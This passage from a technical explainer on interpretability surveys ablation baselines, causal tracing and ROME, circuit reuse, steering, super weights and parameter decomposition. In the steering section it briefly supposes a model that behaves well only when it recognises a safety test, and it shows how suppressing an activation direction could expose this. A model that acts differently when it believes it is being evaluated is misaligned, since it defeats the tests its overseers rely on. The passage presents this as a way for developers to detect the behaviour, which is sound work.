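| Zero | 0 | 100% |
| Mean | 4 | 75% |
| Resampled (the value from another input, picked at random) | 2 or 10 | 37.5% |
| Best constant | 2 | 25% |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 | the original value plus noise | about 24% |

The measured importance of the same component varies by a factor of four across the rows. Setting it to zero has the largest effect because zero is off-distribution. Setting it to its mean of 4 also has a large effect, because the component never produces that value and the later layers happen to treat it like a 10. Adding noise has the smallest effect because it leaves most of the information in place, so a 10 with a little noise is still easy to tell from a 2. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would change almost no answers, and noise with a standard deviation of 10 would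 change about three quarters of them.

The best constant is the proposal of Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They want to know how well the model could have done without the component's information, and they separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component had to say about this input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which can make the later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state they never met in training. To keep spoofing as small as possible, they search for the constant

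a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L( M(x, a), M(x) )

where M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss, a measure of how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do less damage on average. The damage from random replacements is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. In the table, deletion accounts for the 25% and spoofing for everything above it in the first three rows.

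Most of the effect that the older methods measure comes from spoofing. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), which involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median component, replacing the activation with the best constant had 33.0% of the effect of replacing it with the mean, 17.7% of the effect of resampling it and 11.1% of the effect of setting it to zero.

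The method also changes how components rank in importance. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from patching in activations from a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for replacing activations with zero, about 0.83 for the mean and for resampling, and 0.91 for the best constant.

There is usually no formula for a*, so experimenters find it by gradient descent. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) starts from the mean and takes up to 1,000 steps per component. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) does derive a formula, for use in shrinking networks, by approximating the loss as a quadratic:

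c* = Σ hₛaₛ / Σ hₛ − Σ gₛ / Σ hₛ

Here aₛ is the component's activation on example s, and gₛ and hₛ are the slope and curvature of the loss at that activation. The constant is an average of the activations, weighted toward examples where the loss curves most sharply, with a correction for slope.

Whether the best constant is the right replacement depends on the question. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input and the later layers fail without it. The best constant is then 5, so the measured importance is zero. Li and Janson's method measures whether the network needs the component's output to vary on a given task. Someone who wants to remove the component to save memory should set its output to zero instead.

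### Restoring and breaking

In causal tracing, an experimenter copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The experimenter can also copy corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary, in which case the behaviour breaks.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how far the results of restoring and breaking components can differ, using two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. If C needs both A and B, breaking either one stops the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. An experimenter who only restores would conclude that neither matters. If either one is enough for C, restoring either one recovers the behaviour, but breaking only one does nothing because the other is still intact.

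A component can be "sufficient" to restore an output without being able to compute it alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but only because its clean value already reflects what the head copied.

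Results for necessity can mislead in the opposite direction, since in some networks backup components take over when an experimenter disables the main ones.

The software library *reward-lens* (2026) applies these tests to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. People have marked one answer in each training pair as better, so the two answers can serve as the clean and corrupted inputs. Copying activations from the worse answer into the better one tests which components are necessary for the high score, and copying the other way tests which can raise a low score.

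Neither direction is enough to establish a mechanism. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires patching that restores the behaviour, ablation that destroys it, a simpler replacement that preserves it, and effects that carry over to new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. This takes little effort and detects cases where any large disturbance would have had the same effect.

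### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject of each fact lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original activations just before the answer helped, as they expected. Restoring the residual stream earlier, at the last token of the subject's name, also helped, recovering 8.7 points at layer 15. Most of this recovery seemed to come from MLPs, since restoring their contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

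As a further check, they repeated the restorations while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped. Holding attention at its corrupted values did not have this effect. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

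The height of the peaks depends on how the experimenter corrupts the subject. When Zhang and Nanda swapped one landmark for another instead of adding noise, the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. In GPT-2 XL, noise gave peaks two to five times higher than swapping did, depending on how many neighbouring layers they restored at once. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, though, swapping gave the sharper peaks. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model off-distribution. On the IOI task, noise made a helpful attention head appear harmful. Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimised constant and got a sharper map for attention at the last token. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%.

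Meng and colleagues then tested their proposal with ROME, an editing method that changes some of the weights in one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best in the middle layers, which tracing had also pointed to. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

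Hase and colleagues tested whether this holds for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, at each of several layers, they measured how much of the correct answer's probability was restored by tracing. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer, and scored the edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the maximum possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a strong trace at a layer should be easier to change there.

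Edits were not more successful where tracing effects were stronger. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

One reason to be cautious is that ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left plenty to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

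The two papers' results are compatible because Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared facts one by one. Middle layers can have the strongest trace and be the best place to edit on average, even if the trace for a fact about the Space Needle doesn't help predict which layer to edit to change that fact.

This may happen because each layer adds its output to a shared residual stream. Suppose three layers each add 2 to the score for "Seattle", for a total of 6. Editing another layer so that it adds 10 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer, even though that layer had nothing to do with "Seattle". Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others.

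They still see a use for causal tracing. It shows where a model carries information about a fact while processing a sentence, and it drew attention to the last token of the subject, which is still the best token for ROME to target on average. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that many traces of individual facts don't show the expected pattern, and that ROME's edits carry over poorly to reversed or synonymous wordings. Causal tracing therefore reaches the first grade of understanding, locating what matters, for the prompts and the type of corruption used. It doesn't show where to make a repair for individual facts, although people had assumed it did.

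### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

Researchers usually look for more than a single location. They look for a circuit, a small set of connected components that they propose as the mechanism for one behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether the same circuit turns up on different examples of a task, and whether removing it would damage that task specifically or any task. Tests of necessity and sufficiency leave both questions open.

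They studied five models with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, and one Qwen3 model. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each task they took 1,000 examples and used two fast gradient-based approximations to patching, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate each component's importance on each example. The most important 10% of components formed that example's circuit, and components that appeared in at least half of these example circuits formed the task's circuit. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

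They then set each task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They used three measures:

- **Reuse** is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- **Necessity** is how much more accuracy falls when they ablate the circuit than when they ablate a random set of the same size and make-up, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks.

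The table gives the results for EAP-IG, followed by those for RelP.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6%, 78.4% | 3.9%, 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56, 0.11 | 0.49, 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59, 0.14 | 0.49, 0.45 |
| Specificity gap in points, zero ablation | 0.7, 5.4 | 29.4, 26.8 |
| Specificity gap in points, mean ablation | 1.6, 6.9 | 36.1, 30.7 |

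Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur across a task's examples, but ablating another task's circuit lowers accuracy nearly as much as ablating the task's own. Circuits of neurons are specific to their task, but hardly any neurons recur across its examples. These findings hold under both zero and mean ablation, and for heads and MLP blocks the accuracy losses under the two methods have a correlation of 0.97. Li and Subramani didn't test replacing activations with resampled values, noise or the best constant, and with the best constant the losses could well be much smaller.

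Some of the consistency is unsurprising. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so a 10% circuit contains 24 of them. For addition, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks. A circuit that includes nearly every MLP block will recur on every example and every other task. Too few MLP blocks also remain outside the circuit to form a random comparison set with the same mix of components, so the necessity figures for Gemma under EAP-IG are hard to interpret.

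The choice of approximation affected the circuits found more than the choice of task did. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. A published "circuit for addition" therefore partly reflects the method used to find it.

When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that belonged to the addition circuit and to no other task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. A real addition mechanism should produce this kind of difference. For the other tasks, ablating the components exclusive to a task's circuit reduced accuracy elsewhere at least as much as on the task itself. All the tasks had short answers and the models were small, so larger models may separate their tasks better.

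### Steering and suppression

Heads and neurons may simply be the wrong units. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define a feature, the basic unit of what a network represents, as a direction in the space of activations, which can involve many neurons at once. Steering acts on such directions. A common way to find one is to run the model on two sets of prompts, such as formal and casual letters, and subtract one average activation from the other:

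v = (average h on formal letters) − (average h on casual letters)

The experimenter then replaces h with h + αv while the model writes. A positive α should make the text more formal, and a negative α more casual.

To suppress the feature instead, the experimenter removes the part of h along v. If u is v scaled to length 1, the new activation is h − (h·u)u. With h = (3, 1) and u = (1, 0), steering by 2u gives (5, 1) and suppression gives (0, 1). Setting the part along u to zero has the same weakness as zero ablation. A gentler method resets only that part to its average. If the average activation is (2, 0), this gives (2, 1). Li and Janson use this version in some of their tests.

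A direction that produces a behaviour when added to a model's activations need not be one the model normally uses. One step of ROME searches for a vector that, as the output of one MLP, makes the model give a chosen false answer. After Meng and colleagues wrote the result into the weights of GPT-2 XL, the model assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in almost all of 7,500 test cases. The search did not uncover these answers in the model. For example, the model had not already stored the claim that the Space Needle was in Paris.

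Suppression gives more evidence about how a model normally works, because it removes something that was already there. In the Transluce demonstration, for example, suppressing activations for dates and Bible verses corrected the model's comparison of 9.11 with 9.9. Before releasing a model, a developer could use the same approach to test a suspicion that it behaves well in safety tests only because it can tell them from real use. The developer would find a direction that is strong in obvious tests and weak in ordinary conversations, suppress it and repeat the tests. In an invented example, harmful answers rise from 2% to 9%, while suppressing random directions by the same amount leaves them at 2%.

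The developer could then conclude that something along that direction helped cause the good behaviour on these prompts. The label "recognises tests" would still be a guess. The same direction might also help the model detect dangerous requests, and suppressing it would then weaken refusals everywhere. The developer can check this by suppressing the direction on dangerous requests that look nothing like a test. If the model gives more harmful answers there too, the label is wrong or incomplete.

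If harmful answers had stayed at 2%, the developer would have learned much less. The model might not have been distinguishing tests from real use, or might have been doing so along a second direction nobody had found.

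## Changing the trained weights

A changed weight affects every token of every input the network processes afterwards, whereas a steering vector acts only while the experimenter keeps adding it.

Suppose a layer multiplies its incoming activations h by a matrix of weights W. If an experimenter adds ΔW to the matrix, the output becomes

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔW·h

Steering adds the same vector for every input, whereas a weight change adds ΔW·h, which varies with the layer's input activations h. Zeroing a weight of 2 removes 6 from the output when the activation it multiplies is 3, and nothing when that activation is 0. The measured effect of a weight is therefore an average over the inputs the experimenter chose, so a weight that matters only for French will appear to have no effect on an English test set.

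In *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks* (2026), Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou score input features by perturbing the weights attached to each feature instead of the feature's value. They aim to avoid the off-distribution inputs that occlusion creates, and they report results competitive with established methods on simple image networks. But in a fully connected network, a feature acts only through its products with those weights, so zeroing them all is the same as setting the feature to zero, and doubling them is the same as doubling the feature. The method can differ from changing the input only if it changes the weights by different proportions.

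### Ways to change a weight

Each neuron in an MLP has a column of output weights. The layer multiplies this column by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The table shows four ways to change an invented column, (0.1, −0.2, 0.9, −0.4), in a matrix whose largest weight is 1.2.

| Change | New column | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Does the behaviour depend on this neuron's output? |
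| Push to the matrix's maximum | (1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2) | How much harm can these weights do? |
| Multiply by random noise | (0.15, 0, 1.08, 0.2) | How precise do the values have to be? |
| Flatten to the mean magnitude | (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4) | Do the relative sizes matter, if the signs stay the same? |

A fifth way is to remove a direction from the whole matrix W by subtracting a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. The matrix uvᵀ turns an input h into u(v·h), which is u scaled by how much of h lies along v. With v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), the input (3, 5) produces (0, 6) and the input (0, 5) produces (0, 0). Subtracting uvᵀ from W changes the output only for inputs that have a component along v. A low-rank matrix is the sum of a few rank-one matrices.

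### One indispensable number

Llama-7B is a language model with about 7 billion weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting a single weight to zero ruins the model's performance. The table gives the model's average accuracy on seven tests and its perplexity on Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 6 means the model predicts the next token about as well as if it were choosing evenly among six candidates.

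| Version of Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, super activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

On most of the multiple-choice tests, the damaged model did somewhat better than guessing. On a test where it had to supply the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

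Some language models have one activation that is far larger than the rest and stays at the same size and position whatever the prompt. Yu and colleagues found the super weight by looking for the layer where this activation first appears. Each output of a layer is a sum of activations multiplied by weights, so if an output and one of the activations feeding it are both enormous, the weight connecting them is probably responsible. Finding it takes a single run on a single prompt. Most of the models they examined have no more than three super weights, and none has more than six.

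In Llama-7B, the super weight is in an early layer and creates a large activation (the "super activation") that the residual stream carries through the rest of the model. Setting the weight to zero shrinks this activation by 75% and makes common words and punctuation far more likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top choice was "the", at 9.0%.

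Restoring the super activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so it explains only part of the damage. The 42% figure may be too high, because on two of the seven tests the restored model's score matches the original's to two decimal places, which is odd for a model with a perplexity of 721.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, setting two weights to zero raised perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

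They also claim that the effect is not universal, because zeroing the two largest weights in each of five other models made no difference. This doesn't follow, because Yu and colleagues had already shown that zeroing the largest weights is mostly harmless, and that finding super weights requires looking for large activations instead. The five models may well have super weights that this search missed.

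All of a model's behaviour depends on a super weight, so finding one locates something that matters, the first grade of understanding, but does not explain any particular behaviour. The large activation and the suppression of common words are more informative, and Yu and colleagues learned about these by studying what the weight does rather than how much worse the model performs without it. Engineers who round weights to save memory also now know which few to leave exact. Larger units can be similarly indispensable. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small number of pivotal "experts", sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens.

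A weight that a model can't work without isn't necessarily a good one to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B (between 100 and 8,192 of them) on science questions and froze the rest, accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they tried only one seed. They call the large weights they trained super weights, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so nearly all of those weights were merely large.

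### The mutagenesis screen

Geneticists learn what genes do by damaging them one after another and looking at the resulting organisms. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*, applied this approach to Llama2-7b and Zephyr, two models with about 7 billion weights each. To save computing, they changed blocks of 64 by 64 weights instead of single weights. They set every weight in a block to zero, or to the largest or smallest value in its matrix, and compared the model's output with the unmodified model's. They tested every block in all 224 attention and MLP matrices, using prompts for computer code, prompts for descriptions and 21 multiple-choice questions on international law.

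In most cases, pushing a block to an extreme changed the output several orders of magnitude more often than zeroing it. Most of the changes were slight, such as one different answer out of 21. For written text, counting any difference as a change is also a very sensitive measure. The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so a tiny shift in a probability can change one word and then everything after it.

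In the matrices that attention heads use to read content from the residual stream, the most harmful changes fell in the same column of blocks across many layers, column 39 in Llama2-7b and column 32 in Zephyr. Hu and colleagues do not establish why, but the coordinates that Yu and colleagues published suggest a reason. Each column covers 64 channels of the residual stream, and Llama2-7b's super weight writes to channel 2533, which is in column 39. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, whose super weight writes to channel 2070, in column 32. With 64 columns in each model, two matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

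Any weight in those columns that reads the super activation multiplies an enormous number, so making the weight larger causes a large disturbance. If this explains the damage, changing only the weights that read channel 2533 should do nearly as much damage as changing the whole column of blocks. The screen alone only lists the places where changes do harm, but combined with this fact about how the model works, it yields a prediction about some of them.

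One set of changes made Zephyr write poems and dialogues. When asked for the life cycle of the fruit fly, one altered version began its answer with "staring through a microscope". It began 101 of 151 answers with "staring", but did about as well as the original on a full multiple-choice exam. Changes that produced the same opening word tended to have the same row number, even in different layers. Each row corresponds to a channel that the matrix writes to, so in matrices that write to the residual stream, these changes probably act as accidental steering by shifting the same channels from different places in the network. That would explain the shared rows, but not why shifting those channels produces poetry.

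### Noise and the naming errors of people with aphasia

People with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, make characteristic mistakes when they name pictures. Someone shown a butterfly might say "moth" (related in meaning), "buttercup" (similar in sound) or "flitterfly" (not a word). In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a damaged model makes the same mistakes in the same proportions.

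They used LLaVA 1.6, which answers questions about images, and left the part that processes the image intact. In one of its 40 language layers, they chose between 10% and 100% of the 5,120 units at random and multiplied every attached weight w by noise:

w × (1 + ε), where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The tested values of σ ranged from 1.1 to 2.0. Even the lowest is severe, because a weight changes sign whenever ε is below −1, which happens to 18% of the affected weights at σ = 1.1 and 31% at σ = 2.0.

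Combining 40 layers, 10 proportions and 10 noise levels gave 4,000 kinds of damage, each run with 50 random seeds. The tests used only the 158 pictures, out of 175, that the undamaged model had named correctly. A separate classifier, which agreed with experts on 89% of responses, labelled each response as correct or as one of six types of error.

They then compared the damaged models with 278 people with aphasia. For 79.5% of these people, some kind of damage reproduced the counts in all seven categories, within the variation people show when they retake the test. For 97.8%, it reproduced at least six. But the models made far fewer errors of sound than the patients most prone to them, possibly because the language model learned from written text and has little information about how words sound.

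Yang and colleagues searched 4,000 kinds of damage for the one that best matches each person. This is a form of fitting even though it trains no weights, but they stress that they did no fitting to individual patients. They did check that the matches reflect how a person's types of error occur together, not just the range of each type. A stricter test would choose the damage using half of a person's answers and predict the other half.

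We also learn little from the damage about location within a layer. Restricting the noise to the units most active during naming produced an equally good match. A doctor couldn't infer from a matching configuration where a patient's brain is injured, or why the patient says "moth".

### Flattened neurons in medical models

Noise and zeroing change both how strongly a neuron acts and what it writes. To separate the two, *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir, 2026) flattens a neuron's output weights to their mean magnitude and keeps their signs. This preserves the sum of the magnitudes, but the separation is incomplete because the column's Euclidean length can still change. In the table above, it falls from 1.01 to 0.80. The column's direction also changes fairly little, with a cosine of 0.79 between the old and new columns, where 1 would mean the same direction.

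Their measure is the margin, the logit of the right answer to a multiple-choice question minus the logit of the strongest wrong one:

sensitivity = average of (margin before flattening − margin after)

A positive value means that the column's fine structure helps the model prefer the right answer. The study searched for sensitive neurons in four general models and six medical versions, using a quick gradient estimate to choose candidates and fresh questions to confirm them. It found 9 to 31 in each general model and 38 to 66 in each medical one, but estimated that up to 18–27% of those in the medical models could be false positives.

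They then replaced the activations of all these neurons at once with their averages. Accuracy on MedQA, the exam used to find the neurons, fell in all six medical models, by between 6 and 28 percentage points. They didn't do the same to a random set of the same size, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to these neurons. AlphaMed-8B had the largest drop, 28.4 points, but its accuracy on two other medical exams hardly changed, so neurons that seem essential for "medical knowledge" may be essential only for one exam.

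In two of the medical models, flattening the neurons increased the margin on a third exam, PubMedQA, but replacing the neurons' activations with averages slightly lowered accuracy there, by 0.4 and 3.3 points. Shreyas and colleagues point out that the second intervention is different and also affects neurons that help on PubMedQA. Still, a score from one kind of perturbation did not predict even the direction of another's effect. The margin increases were only 0.018 and 0.026 logits, and changes that small rarely alter which answer the model chooses.

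### Using ablation to find the parts

In all of these experiments, the researcher decides in advance whether to change a weight, a block or a neuron. If the network's mechanisms don't line up with these units, testing the units one by one may never reveal the mechanisms. Researchers using parameter decomposition instead look for a way to split up the weights so that most of the pieces can be removed on any given input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

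Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in 2025. APD tries to split a network's weights into simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. For every input, it estimates each component's importance from gradients, keeps the top k components and trains those to reproduce the network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that every component takes as much memory as the whole network, that gradient-based estimates of importance can be wrong, and that researchers have to guess k in advance.

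Their replacement, SPD, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with more parts than rows or columns if necessary.
2. For each input x, use small auxiliary networks to predict every part's causal importance g(x). At 0, removing any amount of the part should leave the output unchanged. At 1, the whole part is needed.
3. Multiply each part by a random number between g(x) and 1. A part with importance 0 gets anything from nothing to full strength, and a part with importance 1 stays whole.
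4. Run the network with these altered parts and compare its output with the original network's output.
5. Adjust the parts and the predictions to reduce the total

(gap between the parts' sum and W) + β₁ × (gap between the outputs) + β₂ × (the same gap with one layer altered at a time) + β₃ × (sum of all the g(x)ᵖ)

where p and the βs are settings. Without the last term, the method could succeed by giving every part an importance of 1.

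The random strengths in step 3 matter because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only tests removing all the unimportant parts at once could classify both as unimportant. Removing only one shifts the output by 5, so SPD has to treat both as important.

### Toy networks with known answers

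Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them, which works because few inputs are active at once. Each input uses its own column of weights, so the right decomposition has five parts. Given 20 parts, SPD used five and shrank the rest to almost nothing. The five pointed in exactly the right directions, and their lengths were within 1% of the true ones on average, whereas APD's parts had been about 10% too short. When Bushnaq and colleagues added a matrix that passes the two numbers on unchanged, SPD found the two further parts they expected, but APD failed.

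In a harder case, a network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. Removing a single neuron would have damaged several functions at once.

The two methods give different results for the weights leading out of the neurons. APD found about 100 separate parts, whereas SPD found 50 that always act together and so amount to a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because k was badly chosen. But SPD also depends on its settings. If β₃ is too high, SPD also splits the block into about 100 parts, and if β₃ is too low, it assigns many parts to a single function. In this toy network, theory and poor reconstruction help to show which value is right. In a language model, researchers can't check the parts against a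 list of known mechanisms, because the mechanisms are what they are trying to discover.

### A language model in ten thousand parts

SPD had previously decomposed a single layer of GPT-2 small. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all four layers of a language model with 67 million weights, about a hundredth of the size of Llama-7B, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to numbers and back. Their method, VPD, adds a search for the most damaging combination of removals, using gradients to adjust how strongly each supposedly unimportant part is kept. It also adds a penalty on parts that are important too often, to stop one part from doing several unrelated jobs.

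They allowed 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 ended up with a role. On average, 205 of these, or 2.1%, are important at any one position in a text. The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model. Differences in loss are hard to judge, so the last column gives how much of the original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Parts used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
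| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each part at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

With a few hundred parts per token, the description performs roughly as well as a model early in training. That is impressive for 2% of the parts, but the description lacks much of what the model learned later.

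The results were less reassuring in the worst-case search, where the divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. By then, the output had nothing to do with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, and some failure is unsurprising when a search can combine thousands of small errors. But the claim that any combination of the unimportant parts can be removed holds only for combinations that are fairly easy to find.

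The choice of test also changes the size of a circuit. Given "< u , v", the model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547 as the next token. A circuit of 14 parts still predicts ">" when the other parts are removed completely, but fails when the search sets the strengths of those other parts. Two of the 14 parts seem to be specific to this bracket. Removing one reduces the probability to 0.158, removing the other reduces it to 0.243, and removing both reduces it to 0.046. With both removed, the model favours other closing symbols, such as ")". These errors are more informative than a fall in accuracy alone, because they are consistent with a model that still applies the rule "close the bracket" but no longer identifies which bracket to close.

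Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to make the model turn every text emoticon into a surprised face, ":o", with as little change as possible elsewhere. The model uses colons for many other purposes, so making "o" likely after every colon wouldn't work. Instead, they picked a part that was active almost only at the start of emoticons. They kept its v, which determines when it acts, and replaced its u with the direction that makes "o" more likely. The edit needed no training, and the probability of "o" rose where they intended.

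They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by adding a trained low-rank matrix to its weights. Trained on 10 examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change near emoticons than the manual edit but more across text in general. Trained on 947 examples, it caused less than the manual edit in both cases. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons on the basis that a few parts seemed to handle nothing else. Even so, they could say in advance which part to change and what would happen, which finding a super weight doesn't make possible.

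## Measuring responses to small shifts in the data

A network trained on slightly different data, such as a little more computer code or legal text, would have slightly different weights. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose to work out how a network is organised from how each of its components would respond to many such shifts in the data. They estimate these responses from the finished network, without retraining it.

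The idea comes from magnetic susceptibility in physics, which is the ratio of a material's magnetisation to the weak magnetic field that produces it. One response reveals little, but the pattern across many responses can reveal structure that nobody can see directly. Chemists, for example, infer the bonds in a molecule from the frequencies of light it absorbs. For a neural network, the shift in the training data corresponds to the field, and the response is a change in how much one component affects the loss. The loss is −log of the probability the model gave the correct next token, averaged over a body of text.

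### From a derivative to a covariance

Let L(w) be the loss on the original training data and L′(w) the loss on some other text, such as code. If a fraction δ of the data is replaced with code, the loss becomes

L_δ(w) = (1 − δ)L(w) + δL′(w)

Retraining on this mixture would produce a single new set of weights, which would also depend on the seed. Baker and colleagues instead consider all the weights near the trained ones, w*, and give each a probability:

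p_δ(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L_δ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

Weights with a lower loss are more probable, and nβ sets how strongly the loss counts. The second term keeps w close to w*, and γ sets how closely.

The measure for a component C is the damage m(w) = L(w) − L(w*), where only C's weights may differ from their trained values. Write ⟨m⟩ for the average of m over the probable weights. The susceptibility of C is the rate at which this average changes as we begin to mix in the code:

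χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨m⟩/dδ, at δ = 0

To calculate it, let D = L′ − L, so that L_δ = L + δD. The average ⟨m⟩ is the integral of m·p_δ divided by the integral of p_δ (before normalising). Differentiating p_δ with respect to δ multiplies it by −nβ·D, and the quotient rule gives

d⟨m⟩/dδ = −nβ·( ⟨mD⟩ − ⟨m⟩⟨D⟩ )

The expression in brackets is the covariance of m and D, so

χ = −Cov(m, D)

Every average on the right is taken at δ = 0, which means on the original data, so we can find the response to a shift without making the shift. We only need a sample of weights near w* and the loss of each sampled network on both kinds of text.

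The derivation is not specific to language. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses the same definition for networks trained on physical data, and *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) adapts it to Turing machines, which are idealised computers.

### Two components and two patterns

Suppose a model has two components, A and B. Repeated phrases and closing brackets each make up a quarter of its text. Damaging A affects only repeated phrases, and damaging B affects only closing brackets. We sample two settings of A's weights and measure how much each loss rises. All numbers are invented.

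| Sample | All text (m) | Repeated phrases | Closing brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 0 |

For repeated phrases, D is 4 − 1 = 3 in the first sample and 12 − 3 = 9 in the second. The average of mD is (1×3 + 3×9)/2 = 15, and the product of the averages is 2×6 = 12. The covariance is 3, so χ = −3. For closing brackets, D is −1 and −3, the covariance is −1, and χ = +1. B gives the same numbers with the two patterns swapped. Together they form the response matrix:

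| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | −3 | +1 |
| Closing brackets | +1 | −3 |

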